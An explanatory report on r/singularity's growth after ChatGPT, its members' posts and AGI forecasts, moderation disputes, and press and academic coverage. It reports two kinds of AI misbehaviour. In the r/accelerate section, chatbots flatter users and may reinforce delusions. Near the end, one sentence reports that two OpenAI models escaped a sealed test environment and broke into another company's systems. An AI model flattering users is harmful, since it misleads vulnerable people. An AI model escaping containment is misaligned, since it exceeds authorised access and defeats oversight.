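# r/singularity since ChatGPT: how a small Reddit forum became a mass venue for AI news and predictions

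## What is r/singularity, and how did it grow to about four million members?

r/singularity is a forum on Reddit about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. It opened in January 2008 and stayed small for more than a decade. In November 2022 the company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that put advanced AI in front of anyone with a browser, and over the next two years more than three million people joined the forum. By November 2026 it had about four million members, who post AI news there, argue and joke about it, and predict when machines will overtake people.

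Reddit is a discussion website, founded in 2005, whose users submit links, text and images and vote each other's submissions up or down. It consists of many thousands of subreddits, which are forums on one subject each, with names that begin with "r/". Volunteer moderators write and enforce each subreddit's rules, in addition to Reddit's sitewide rules. A user becomes a member of a subreddit by clicking to subscribe, and doesn't have to post or come back to remain one.

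### The idea behind the name

The word "singularity" in this sense goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had had about technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this might happen. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

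The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" in a 1983 magazine piece and a 1993 essay. In the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He chose the word because he thought nobody could see past the event. The best-known date for the singularity comes from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extended trends in technology to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he repeated both dates in 2024. His approach fits poorly with Vinge's idea, since it extends trends past the point where Vinge thought prediction stopped. Some critics doubt that a singularity will happen at all. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig observe that progress in a given technology tends to speed up and then level off. Others think the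 singularity has already started. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity".

In April 2024, the forum's sidebar, the panel that introduces a subreddit to visitors, contained a brief version of much of this history, including Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates. A statement of purpose above it described a community that studies the creation of superintelligence, a system far beyond people in nearly all intellectual tasks, and expects such a system "in the near future". The statement ended with the view that "deliberate action ought to be taken to ensure that the Singularity benefits humanity".

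So besides a topic, the forum had an official forecast, that superintelligence was close, and an official moral position, that its benefits were not automatic. New members did not have to agree with either claim, or even read them. The statement also did not specify what the deliberate action should be, or whether it could include slowing AI down. Some members eventually left over the question of slowing down and joined a stricter forum, r/accelerate.

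### Membership since 2013

The fullest record of the forum's growth is The Hive Index's *About r/singularity*, an entry in a directory of online communities that lists the members gained each year. The forum gained between 5,000 and 8,000 members a year from 2013 to 2018, then 17,000 in 2019, 33,000 in 2020 and 42,000 in 2021, so its growth was already accelerating before ChatGPT. The list has no entry for 2022. The forum gained 1.6 million members in 2023, 1.8 million in 2024, 342,000 in 2025 and 223,000 in 2026 up to November.

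These gains add up to 4.09 million members, close to the directory's rounded total of 4.0 million. About five-sixths of them, 3.4 million, came in 2023 and 2024. Growth then fell nearly as abruptly as it had risen, with a gain in 2025 about four-fifths smaller than in 2024. The forum added some 150,000 members a month in 2024 and about 20,000 a month in the year to November 2026. September 2026 stands out in that last year with a gain of 39,000, and the cause is undocumented.

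Three counts from other sources provide a check on the directory's figures. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (Qi, Pan and colleagues, 2023) put the membership at over 955,000 in mid-2023. A mirror copy of the forum's front page, dated by its posts to late April 2024, showed 2,264,966 subscribers. *Subreddits Similar To*, a page from the Reddit keyword-tracking service Notifier, listed 3,809,357 on 9 January 2026. The last row of the table below compares the directory's total with its own yearly gains, so it tests only whether the directory is consistent with itself. The right-hand column is a running total of those gains, assuming that members joined evenly through each year.

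| Date | Members reported | Origin | Sum of yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | none | none | 0.13 million |
| Mid-2023 | over 955,000 | Qi and colleagues | 0.93 million |
| Late April 2024 | 2,264,966 | mirror copy of the forum page | 2.3 million |
| 9 January 2026 | 3,809,357 | Notifier | 3.88 million |
| November 2026 | about 4.0 million | The Hive Index | 4.09 million |

The sums and the reported figures never differ by more than about 3 per cent, which is as close as can be expected when figures are rounded to the nearest hundred thousand. But all of these counts presumably come from Reddit's own subscriber counter, read by different people on different days. Their agreement confirms that the directory copied the counter correctly, not how many of the accounts people still use.

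The missing year, 2022, matters because ChatGPT came out at the end of it. The Hive Index's *About r/artificial*, the entry for a general AI forum, also skips 2022, so the gap is probably in the tracker's data and unrelated to r/singularity. Working back from the January 2026 count, and allowing for rounding, at most 35,000 people could have joined in 2022 and the years before 2013 combined. Since the forum gained 42,000 members in 2021 alone, the "2023" figure most likely covers two years, and the usual estimate of 130,000 members before ChatGPT is most likely an estimate for the end of 2021. The number just before ChatGPT's release was probably some tens of thousands higher.

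The source of the directory's most recent figures is also unclear. The directory credits its data to GummySearch, a tool for analysing Reddit audiences. According to Create and Grow, a marketing blog, GummySearch closed on 30 November 2025, yet the directory lists monthly gains for a full year after that date. Either the credit is out of date or the numbers come from a source the directory does not name. The January 2026 count supports the directory's figures up to that month, but the directory is the only source for the 223,000 members added since, and therefore for the rounded total of four million.

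### What a member count leaves out

Membership is the usual measure of a subreddit's size, but it can overstate current interest because people who lose interest in a forum, or in Reddit altogether, can stop visiting without unsubscribing. *How Reddit Grows*, from the University of Alabama research group ARRG, compares subscribers to the followers or audiences of other media. It argues in favor of the measure that people who stop liking a forum's posts will unsubscribe, so the count should fall when interest does.

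In September 2025 Reddit removed member counts from subreddit pages, explaining that they were "often a measure of a subreddit's age and not current activity" (Tubefilter, 2025). The counts also left out the many people who read without joining. Reddit replaced them with two weekly figures. "Visitors" is the number of different people who open the subreddit in a week, averaged over the latest 28 days, and "Contributions" is the week's total of posts and comments, excluding those removed by moderators or Reddit. Harding (2025), in *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*, noted that the older version of the site lost the member count without gaining the new figures. Moderators can still see member counts, according to TechBriefly's *Reddit removes subscriber counts adds 7 day metrics* (2025), and the January 2026 count shows that outside services could still obtain them four months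 after the change.

No dated figure for r/singularity's weekly visitors appears to have been published. Reddit's *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* ranked the twenty most visited subreddits on 20 November 2025, excluding adult ones. r/singularity was not on the list, so it had fewer weekly visitors than r/news, which ranked twentieth with 4.72 million. That figure is only a loose upper limit, since it exceeds the forum's entire membership at the time.

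Post counts are a better guide to activity than member counts. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, collected posts from 39 subreddits between ChatGPT's release and the end of June 2025. r/singularity accounted for 77,729 of them, or about 82 a day. r/artificial had 50,374, about two-thirds as many, though it had less than a third of the members by mid-2025. r/OpenAI and r/ArtificialInteligence (the misspelling is part of its name) each produced nearly as many posts as r/singularity. Post counts are imperfect, since strict moderators can hold them down and a single post may draw thousands of comments, but they suggest that many members read without taking part, if they read at all. Qi and colleagues described the forum's 955,000 members in 2023 as people who "actively engage" in its conversations, which a member count cannot show.

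Four million members is a moderate size by Reddit's standards. Notifier's *Complete Subreddit Directory* listed r/singularity with 3.8 million members, r/technology with 20.0 million and r/funny with 66.9 million.

### Why it grew

The release of ChatGPT is the best-supported explanation for the growth, though the only evidence is timing. The forum gained 38 times as many members in 2023 as in 2021, or about 19 times as many per year if the 2023 figure also covers 2022. r/artificial also grew faster, gaining 26,000 members in 2021 and 491,000 in 2023. Moderators or regulars of either forum are unlikely to have caused a change that happened in both at once. GPT-4, the much stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023, probably attracted more people. More than 800,000 had joined by the middle of that year, but without monthly figures nobody can tell how many joined because of each release.

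Interest in the subject was not enough by itself to make a forum grow this large. r/AGI opened on the same day in 2008 as r/singularity. It is named for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Pessianzadeh and colleagues found 4,534 posts on r/AGI, and r/singularity had seventeen times as many over the same period.

ChatGPT explains the growth in 2024 less well. r/artificial gained 342,000 members that year, 30 per cent fewer than the year before, while r/singularity's gain went up. In 2025 both gains fell, r/artificial's by a further 38 per cent and r/singularity's by 81 per cent. Something seems to have pushed people towards r/singularity in particular for about two years and then stopped.

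Reddit's own recommendations could have had that effect. In February 2022, according to a Contrary Research profile of the company, Reddit launched a Discover feature that suggested communities tailored to each user. If Reddit had recommended r/singularity to large numbers of new users and later recommended it less, the result would look much like the figures for 2023 to 2025, which show a steep climb, a sudden flattening, and a great many members who rarely post. This is a guess based on the shape of the curve, since no public record shows how often Reddit recommended the forum or whether that changed.

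Reddit's overall growth can explain only a small part of r/singularity's. The site had 97.2 million daily users in the third quarter of 2024, according to Backlinko's *Reddit Usage and Growth Statistics*, and 116 million in November 2025, by Reddit's own count. Create and Grow puts the figure at 130.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes part of the traffic to a change in how Google ranks Reddit discussions. Daily users therefore rose by about a third in less than two years, while the number of people joining r/singularity fell sharply.

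r/ChatGPT makes a useful comparison because its link to the product is beyond doubt. Its first day was 1 December 2022, the day after the release. Within its first year, by the account in Sherwood News' *Subpar*, it had 2.8 million members, a size that r/singularity, almost fifteen years older, reached only around the late summer of 2024. It was far busier too, with 402,353 posts in the collection by Pessianzadeh and colleagues, about five times r/singularity's number. It also cooled sooner. Sherwood News described a forum whose membership growth had slowed and whose daily comments had fallen to roughly half their level in April 2023, and the most popular post of the preceding month was a meme complaining that the chatbot had become dumber. r/singularity kept growing fast for at least another year.

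*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts up to November 2025 and found that users came to treat ChatGPT as an ordinary consumer product, a process the paper calls "domestication". Among posts asking for help, the share that asked how to use the chatbot or sought guidance fell from 61 per cent in January 2023 to 26 per cent in November 2025, while complaints that it was not working as expected rose from 17 to 32 per cent. Posts about particular uses, such as programming or role-playing games, became rarer. The main exception was posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support or growing attached to it, which increased from May 2024 on.

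Dai and colleagues argue that people post about what seems new to them or stirs strong feeling, and that a tool they use every day gradually stops doing either. r/singularity was less vulnerable to this loss of interest because it was never about one product. Each new system from any company gave its members a fresh reason to revise their guesses about when the singularity would arrive.

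## What do members post and predict, and how have moderation and disagreement shaped the forum?

Members of r/singularity mostly post AI news, speculation about where AI is heading, or jokes about either. Nobody appears to have sorted all of the forum's posts by type, but two small samples, from April 2024 and November 2026, give an idea of the mix.

### What members post

A mirror copy of the forum's front page from late April 2024 contains 22 posts made over about 21 hours. The forum averaged 82 posts a day in that period, so the page was probably a selection. Some posts reported company news, such as the drug maker Moderna's partnership with OpenAI and Sam Altman's statement that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4. Nine of the 22 were members' own questions, arguments or satire. One member asked whether artists would stop objecting to AI images if they received royalties. Another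 wanted conversations with chatbots to have the same legal protection as conversations with a doctor. A third asked whether people would treat AI companions with moral respect, and said they already thanked Google Maps. Another suggested that AI might one day "drive" the bodies of lobotomized monkeys, and called this a horrible thought.

For November 2026, the Hive Index directory counted posts by flair, the category label on each post. It found 31 labelled "AI", 11 "Meme", 11 "Discussion", 9 "Shitposting" (deliberately silly posts) and 5 "Video". The directory does not explain how it chose these 67 posts, and the forum had earlier averaged more than two thousand a month. Memes and shitposts make up 30 per cent of the sample, whereas only three of the 22 posts from April 2024 were obviously jokes. The two samples are too small, and were drawn too differently, to show that the forum has become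 less serious.

The labels also describe the posts' content only loosely. The "AI" posts included a report on an $875 million air traffic tool and a claim that the AI company Anthropic expected a "hard takeoff" (a sudden leap in AI's abilities) in office work within a year. A report of a Microsoft Outlook outage was under "Discussion". Posts about Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, appeared under every label except "AI".

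Two outside digests cover the spring of 2026 in more detail. The Lurk Report's *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, a newsletter issue, describes about a month of the forum, and Generative AI Newsroom (2026) has automated daily summaries from late March to mid-April. Robots drew the most attention. The Lurk Report counted 26 posts about them, with more than 48,000 upvotes and 8,700 comments, and members reacted most to a robot that had beaten a human half-marathon time. But under a video of an acrobatic Boston Dynamics robot, one commenter demanded to see it "doing laundry and folding clothes".

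Jobs came up repeatedly in the daily summaries. According to The Lurk Report, the economic argument had moved from lost wages to who would own the AI systems. In a thread about Altman and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, a commenter wrote that it "would be insufficient if 20 people owned everything" and argued for broader collective ownership of companies. Another popular post was a joke that Anthropic would reach 100 per cent of the world's economic output in 21 months.

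Members also argued about what counts as evidence of progress. On 26 March they mainly discussed the launch of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for themselves, and much of the debate was about its method. Differences in method later had a large effect on scores. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the test with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

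Expertise did not settle these quarrels either. When members disputed a DeepMind researcher's views on machine consciousness, one remarked sarcastically that long experience in neuroscience and AI was evidently not enough, since "our redditors know it better". The Lurk Report concluded that the forum's old fight between sceptics and accelerationists, who want AI developed faster, had become messier. This is one writer's reading of one month, but the recurring disputes about benchmarks in the daily summaries fit it reasonably well.

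### Timelines and prediction threads

A timeline is a member's forecast of when AGI or ASI (artificial superintelligence) will arrive. Some members put theirs in their user flair, a short label shown beside a username. For example, a member whose flair reads "AGI 2027, ASI 2030" expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence three years later.

No one appears to have counted these flairs, so the distribution of members' timelines is unknown. A count would be hard to interpret, because those who display a date have probably thought more about the subject than most of the four million members, and a flair chosen in 2023 stays until its owner changes it.

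Members also post predictions in a yearly thread. *r/singularity ·Thursday, January 1, 2026* (2026), an automated digest of posts, records the tenth annual "Singularity Predictions" thread, so the first would have appeared at about the end of 2016. The opening post looked back on a decade of forecasts for AGI, ASI and the singularity. It argued that the debate had moved from whether generative AI was real progress to what it could do in practice, such as planning, using tools and coordinating tasks. Nobody seems to have published a tally of the dates members gave in any of the ten threads.

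An informal thread from November 2022 gives some idea of the range of predictions. A member called ryusan8989 asked what others expected from 2023, and the replies mention Meta's withdrawal of its language model Galactica, which dates the thread to shortly before ChatGPT's release. One member had long expected AGI by 2025, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, which requires passing a set of specific tests. Another predicted it for 2026. A third thought AGI would come by the end of 2023 if making models larger was enough, but doubted that it was. Someone else had once found 2045 plausible and had since moved to 2030. One member joked that AGI would come out on 1 January 2023, "much to everyone's surprise".

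The members predicted the near future better than they predicted AGI. The reply with the most votes said GPT-4 would be the biggest AI event of the coming year, and another correctly predicted its release in the first quarter of 2023. But one well-received reply, posted in the two weeks before ChatGPT came out, said 2023 would be much like 2022 for the average person because the important advances would stay in the laboratory.

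### How the dates fared

The April 2024 page includes two forecasts that can now be checked, one from David Shapiro, an enthusiast who makes videos about AI, and one from a large group of experts. A member shared Shapiro's predictions for the next five years, commenting that he "still predicts AGI this year and ASI soon after".

No system in 2024 matched people across most intellectual tasks, so by the ordinary definition the forecast failed. Even the most generous date for AGI's arrival would make the forecast nearly two years early. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Without one, a forecast of AGI can't clearly succeed or fail.

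Predicting AI progress too early, as Shapiro did, was common. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, found that predictions about 2025 made from 2023 to 2025 mostly overestimated AI's progress. The review adds that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make striking short-term predictions, so its sample leans towards optimists. Members who post timelines probably lean towards optimism too.

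The expert forecast came from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2017. The member who shared it listed the median date for each of several dozen tasks and asked how the dates matched reality. One task, routinely coming up with and proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals without help, had a median date of 2059.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking proofs, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A person guided the approach and the idea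 for the theorem did not come from the AI, so this does not quite complete the task in the survey. But the result is far harder than a typical journal paper, and it came 33 years before the median date. The Hive Index lists a video called "AI Closes in on the Riemann Hypothesis" among r/singularity's posts from that month.

The researchers' forecasts look decades too late on mathematics and were too early on housework, and an average of their dates would have concealed both errors. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by 2021, but in 2026 the commenter under the Boston Dynamics video was still asking to see one do it. Their forecast that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres by 2027 looks about right after the half-marathon. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. The same researchers gave AI a 50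 per cent chance of outperforming people at all tasks within 45 years, but gave the same chance of automating all jobs only within 120 years.

Experts in a more recent survey still gave much later dates than a flair like "AGI 2027". The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, answered 2047. Part of the gap between these dates and the flair comes from the milestone, which is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. A system could match ordinary people at most intellectual tasks and still lose to the best lawyers. The panel also answered in April and May, before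 the autumn's results in mathematics. The 2016 survey is a reason not to treat the experts' dates as settled, but some of its dates were too early and others too late, so it doesn't show that the members' dates are better.

### "Feel the AGI"

Many people say AGI is close without naming a year, and one phrase for this is "feel the AGI". The phrase comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until 2024. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (November 2023) that Sutskever used it constantly at work and led employees in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. Employees also made it into a reaction emoji for their internal chat.

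Some people at OpenAI used the phrase "feel the AGI" seriously. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a team with Sutskever on controlling future superintelligent systems, resigned over the company's approach to safety. In his parting message, reported by Fortune (2024), he told colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with the gravity that their work called for. He meant this as a warning, because people who really believed that AGI was coming would be more careful.

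The phrase also became a joke outside the company. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, on the news site Futurism, puts the heading "Feel The AGI" above its account of Sutskever telling colleagues they would need a bunker. Members of r/singularity were already joking about Sutskever. He had dropped out of sight after helping to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a decision that OpenAI soon reversed, and one post on the April 2024 page consists of little more than the title "Found Ilya". There is no record of when members began using "feel the AGI" themselves, or how often they mean it. The phrase suits a forum where the same people may post forecasts and memes, because a reader often can't tell whether it is a forecast or a meme.

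### Rules and moderators

In April 2024 the forum's sidebar had four posting rules:

1. On-topic posts
2. Discussion posts encouraged
3. No self-promotion or advertising
4. Be respectful

Only the third rule forbids anything, and none requires members to hold any view about AI. The reach of the first depends on how widely the moderators define the topic. One member on the same page wrote about taking too many photographs and hoping that AGI would one day sort them. The title included "yes, I think this is singularity related", apparently because the member expected an objection. The third rule also leaves room for judgment. On 1 January 2026 a member both sought criticism and publicized their own work by posting a self-made framework for AI ethics, linking to its documentation and inviting others to break it.

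No public history of the moderating team seems to exist, and little is known about how the moderators have applied these rules or whether they have changed them. Moderators normally decide which flairs a subreddit offers, so the "Shitposting" flair suggests that by 2026 they accepted silly posts if members labelled them. It is unclear whether r/singularity joined the blackout of June 2023, when moderators closed thousands of subreddits in protest at Reddit's new charges for third-party apps.

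### The stricter forum

Because the rules did not require members to want a singularity, the forum's growth brought in many who doubted that one was near or feared what it would do. Some enthusiasts disliked the result. Latin Times (2025) describes r/accelerate as a "pro-AI, pro-singularity alternative" to more sceptical forums, and names r/singularity as one of them. However, r/singularity's own statement of purpose predicted superintelligence in the near future.

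r/accelerate excludes "decels", its members' word for people who want AI slowed down or stopped. In principle a decel is different from a sceptic. Someone may think that AGI is fifty years away and wish it would hurry, while another person expects it next year and wants to prevent it. Only the second is a decel. In practice the two overlap in the complaints about r/singularity, and a forum founded to get away from sceptical company is unlikely to attract many sceptics, even if its rules would let them in.

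In 2025 the moderators of r/accelerate announced that they had also quietly banned more than 100 people on their own side, according to 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions*. These users believed they had made an incredible discovery or had "created a god or become a god", and some claimed to have unlocked spiritual truths or built "recursive AI". The moderators blamed chatbots, and one called the large language models behind them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for excessive flattery). On this account, a chatbot praises a user's grand idea, and the user returns with a grander one.

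The number of bans comes from the moderators, who are not clinicians, so it doesn't measure how common such delusions are. Their explanation has some support from OpenAI. Latin Times quotes the company's admission that its model GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" because OpenAI had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. Flattery could plausibly have reinforced the beliefs, but the admission doesn't show that it caused them, and some of these users may have been ill before they used a chatbot.

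People who prefer a selective forum have a reasonable case. In an open forum, members who accept that AI is advancing quickly have to defend that premise repeatedly before they can discuss its implications. In a post on r/singularity at the start of 2026, a user recalled a 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that AGI would transform society while people went on asking whether it was "really reasoning". Moderators can reduce this repetition by excluding the people who ask such questions, and they can remove posts by deluded users before other members encourage those users.

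The case for an open forum is that critics catch mistakes. On 31 December 2025, a member of r/singularity posted a correction to recent claims that AI had just solved a string of problems left open by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By the following April, members were discussing reports that OpenAI had solved five more of them. Readers who had seen the correction could better judge the later reports because they knew that such claims had been wrong before. Members of a forum of enthusiasts can also correct each other, but they have less reason to look for errors in news they hoped to hear.

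In theory, the open forum is better for forecasting, because predictions improve when people with different views attack them, but nobody has compared the two forums' records. An open forum could still justify the bans for delusion under a rule about staying on topic. These bans protect other members, but they could make things worse for the person banned, who loses a place where people might have disagreed and is left with a chatbot that rarely did.

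## How have AI executives, journalists and scholars used and described the forum?

The best-documented case of an AI executive using r/singularity is a comment Sam Altman wrote in September 2023. He repeated a rumour from X (formerly Twitter) and soon explained that he was joking.

### The Jimmy Apples rumour

On 18 September 2023 an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples posted that AGI had "been achieved internally", meaning at OpenAI. Most people didn't believe it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay written shortly afterwards. Some gave the account a little credit because it had predicted GPT-4's release date and mentioned Gobi, an unreleased OpenAI model, months before the news site The Information did.

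This record was weaker than it looked. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, Jorterder argued that Apples was a credible insider (*Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally*, 2023). A commenter replied that the account deleted its posts every few months, so the evidence for its successes came from third parties. The commenter also suspected "a common trick used by sports fans on twitter", presumably posting many predictions and later deleting the wrong ones. One supposed success was a claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

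About a week after the original post, the Apples account went offline and a member of r/singularity started a thread about it. Altman, who had once briefly run Reddit, replied by repeating the rumour, "agi has been achieved internally". It was his first Reddit comment in seven years, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman teases AGI*, a newsletter sent the next day. He then edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that "when agi is achieved it will not be announced with a reddit comment".

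Readers of the thread were likely to get the joke because they were already discussing the account that had made the claim. By 26 September, Altman's comment was also circulating on X, where people could see it without the rest of the thread.

### From a joke to a news story

Some of Altman's colleagues played along, including the OpenAI researcher Will Depue, who posted an AI-generated image of the company's offices overflowing with paperclips. The image referred to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity in the process. DailyAI, an AI news site, reported that many people accused Altman of trolling, and called the joke "perhaps a little jarring" when people were worried about AI.

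The Rundown AI said Altman had trolled the AI community and sent it "into a frenzy". It noted that news broke a couple of hours later that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of up to $90 billion, and asked whether this was a coincidence. It offered no evidence of a connection, and investors on that scale could have asked OpenAI directly what it had built.

Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, opened its report with Altman "declaring that his company had achieved human-level" AI and didn't mention that he had been joking until the second paragraph. It later described people wondering whether there was more to the story. The report and DailyAI's article tidy up the wording of Altman's edit in the same way and include the same material on Bostrom and Depue. One probably drew on the other, or both drew on an earlier report, so fewer journalists probably looked into the comment than the number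 of articles suggests.

Later in 2023, an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with threats to human survival, called the comment "a huge deal" and compared it to a top scientist posting "Fusion works". The article's opening paragraphs don't mention that Altman had taken the claim back.

The rumour also persisted after his edit. In a second LessWrong post on 28 September, *Investigating the rumors of OpenAI achieving AGI*, Jorterder (2023) asked other users to look into it, assign probabilities to it and bet on it. Other users were unimpressed and voted both of Jorterder's posts below zero.

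The rumour started on X, passed through r/singularity, and returned to X before it reached the news sites. The forum brought Altman together with people who knew the rumour, but the sentence became news because he posted it. Apples had posted the same words a week earlier to little effect, and The Algorithmic Bridge attributed the difference to their "coming out of the right mouth".

The essay also argued that outsiders would probably be unable to check whether a company had built AGI, so it proposed that timelines forecast when a sufficiently influential person would first claim AGI on strong enough evidence. It predicted that this person would be Altman and that a technical report would support his claim.

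Altman was right that the announcement wouldn't be a Reddit comment. At a September 2026 press briefing for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). This claim was much vaguer. When asked whether it was a formal declaration, Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thought AGI had become a marketing term.

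### Other contact with AI companies

There is little other evidence of AI executives or researchers taking part in r/singularity under their own names. In January 2025, another rumour that OpenAI had built AGI spread on X, and Altman answered it there. Fortune (2025) quoted him complaining that "twitter hype is out of control again" and telling fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold.

Altman has also taken questions from Reddit users in an "ask me anything" session, where he said that AGI was "achievable with current hardware". Tangermann called this claim bold but largely meaningless in *Sam Altman Says AGI Is "Achievable With Current Hardware"*. No evidence links the session to r/singularity, and there seems to be no record of a similar session on the forum itself. Staff of AI companies may well read the forum or post there under pseudonyms, but outsiders could not count them.

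Altman said on a podcast in July 2026 that the singularity had begun and that he had been waiting for this his whole life. In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) disputed that it had begun, noting that he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into another company's systems. Members of r/singularity had been using the word for years, but so had many others, and there is no reason to think Altman picked it up from them.

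### How journalists describe it

Most journalists who name r/singularity describe its subject but not its members. In 2023, DailyAI and Samaa TV both introduced it as a place for discussing the technological singularity, context that readers needed to follow a story about Altman.

The newsletter The Lurk Report gave a fuller and more sympathetic description in spring 2026. It granted that a month of posts "looked scattered if you only read the headlines", but found that they shared the question of what happens once capable AI enters classrooms, companies, security work and war. The newsletter looks for patterns in forums, so it had a reason to find one here.

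Harsh press descriptions of the forum are harder to find. The closest comes from the Latin Times, which listed it among the more sceptical forums, and only an enthusiast would consider that a criticism.

Journalists writing about a product tend to look at places other than r/singularity. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reported that r/ChatGPT filled with complaints almost immediately, partly because OpenAI was making everyone use the new model. r/ChatGPT was a natural place to look for unhappy customers, but the reaction on r/singularity might have been at least as interesting, since many members had been waiting for GPT-5 as a test of their timelines.

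### The study by Qi and colleagues

The main academic study to include r/singularity is by Qi and colleagues, computer scientists and a political scientist at the University of Rochester. They examined what Reddit users said and felt about AI after ChatGPT's release. Using 14 search terms, such as "ChatGPT", "LLM" and "artificial intelligence", they gathered 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, written between 30 November 2022 and 8 June 2023. r/singularity had the most, with 6,797 comments from 2,674 users, a fifth of all the comments collected.

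The table shows the ten subreddits with the most comments, the group the researchers placed each one in, and whether its comments leaned positive or negative.

| Subreddit | Comments | Authors | Group | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/singularity | 6,797 | 2,674 | technical | positive |
| r/technology | 2,440 | 1,864 | technical | negative |
| r/ArtificialInteligence | 1,761 | 846 | technical | positive |
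| r/Futurology | 1,498 | 1,020 | non-technical | negative |
| r/artificial | 1,259 | 727 | technical | negative |
| r/aiwars | 1,227 | 249 | technical | negative |
| r/OpenAI | 1,177 | 736 | technical | positive |
| r/wallstreetbets | 1,087 | 740 | non-technical | positive |
| r/ChatGPT | 853 | 593 | technical | positive |
| r/slatestarcodex | 665 | 275 | non-technical | negative |

Although Qi and colleagues attributed r/singularity's first place to its large membership, that can't be the whole explanation. r/technology is much larger but supplied just over a third as many comments, and r/ChatGPT was far busier but supplied an eighth as many. The sample also contains only about 36 comments a day from r/singularity, less than half the forum's average number of daily posts. The ranking therefore probably reflects what the search returned more than where people discussed AI most.

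The researchers sorted the comments by topic using BERTopic, a program that groups comments with similar meanings and picks out the words typical of each group. It found 232 topics. The largest was the consciousness and intelligence of AI, with 1,488 comments, while AI and jobs came tenth with 581. The ten largest topics covered only 29 per cent of the comments. Discussion on r/singularity was spread fairly evenly over these ten, whereas art dominated r/aiwars, a forum for arguments about AI.

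GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, then labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative. The researchers checked its labels against 200 comments that two of them had labelled by hand, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.7. This score combines how often a label is right with how many of the comments that deserve the label receive it, and its maximum is 1. The task was also hard for people, as the two researchers' agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sarcasm, which is common on r/singularity, is an obvious source of error.

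The positive leaning of r/singularity is easy to misread, because the study's measure is relative. For each forum the researchers calculated

p = n / N

where N is the number of positive comments in the whole sample and n is the number of those that came from the forum. They did the same for negative comments and compared the two shares. Suppose a sample has 1,000 positive and 2,000 negative comments, and one forum wrote 250 of the positive ones and 400 of the negative ones. Its shares are 25 and 20 per cent, so it leans positive, even though most of its opinionated comments are negative. By this formula, r/singularity was more positive about AI than the sample as a whole, which doesn't establish that its members were mostly positive.

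### Were the technical forums more polarised?

The study's best-known finding is that technical communities were more polarised about AI than others. The researchers ran comments from the ten forums in the table through LIWC, a program that counts words associated with particular emotions and attitudes, and compared the average scores of the technical forums with those of the others. Comments in the technical forums scored higher on both positive emotion (by 0.056) and negative emotion (by 0.102), though the difference in positive emotion was only weakly significant, at the 10 per cent level.

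Higher averages on both scores are poor evidence of polarisation, because a community whose members all mix excitement with worry would produce the same averages as one split into two distant camps. The safer conclusion is that people in the technical forums used more emotional language, particularly negative language.

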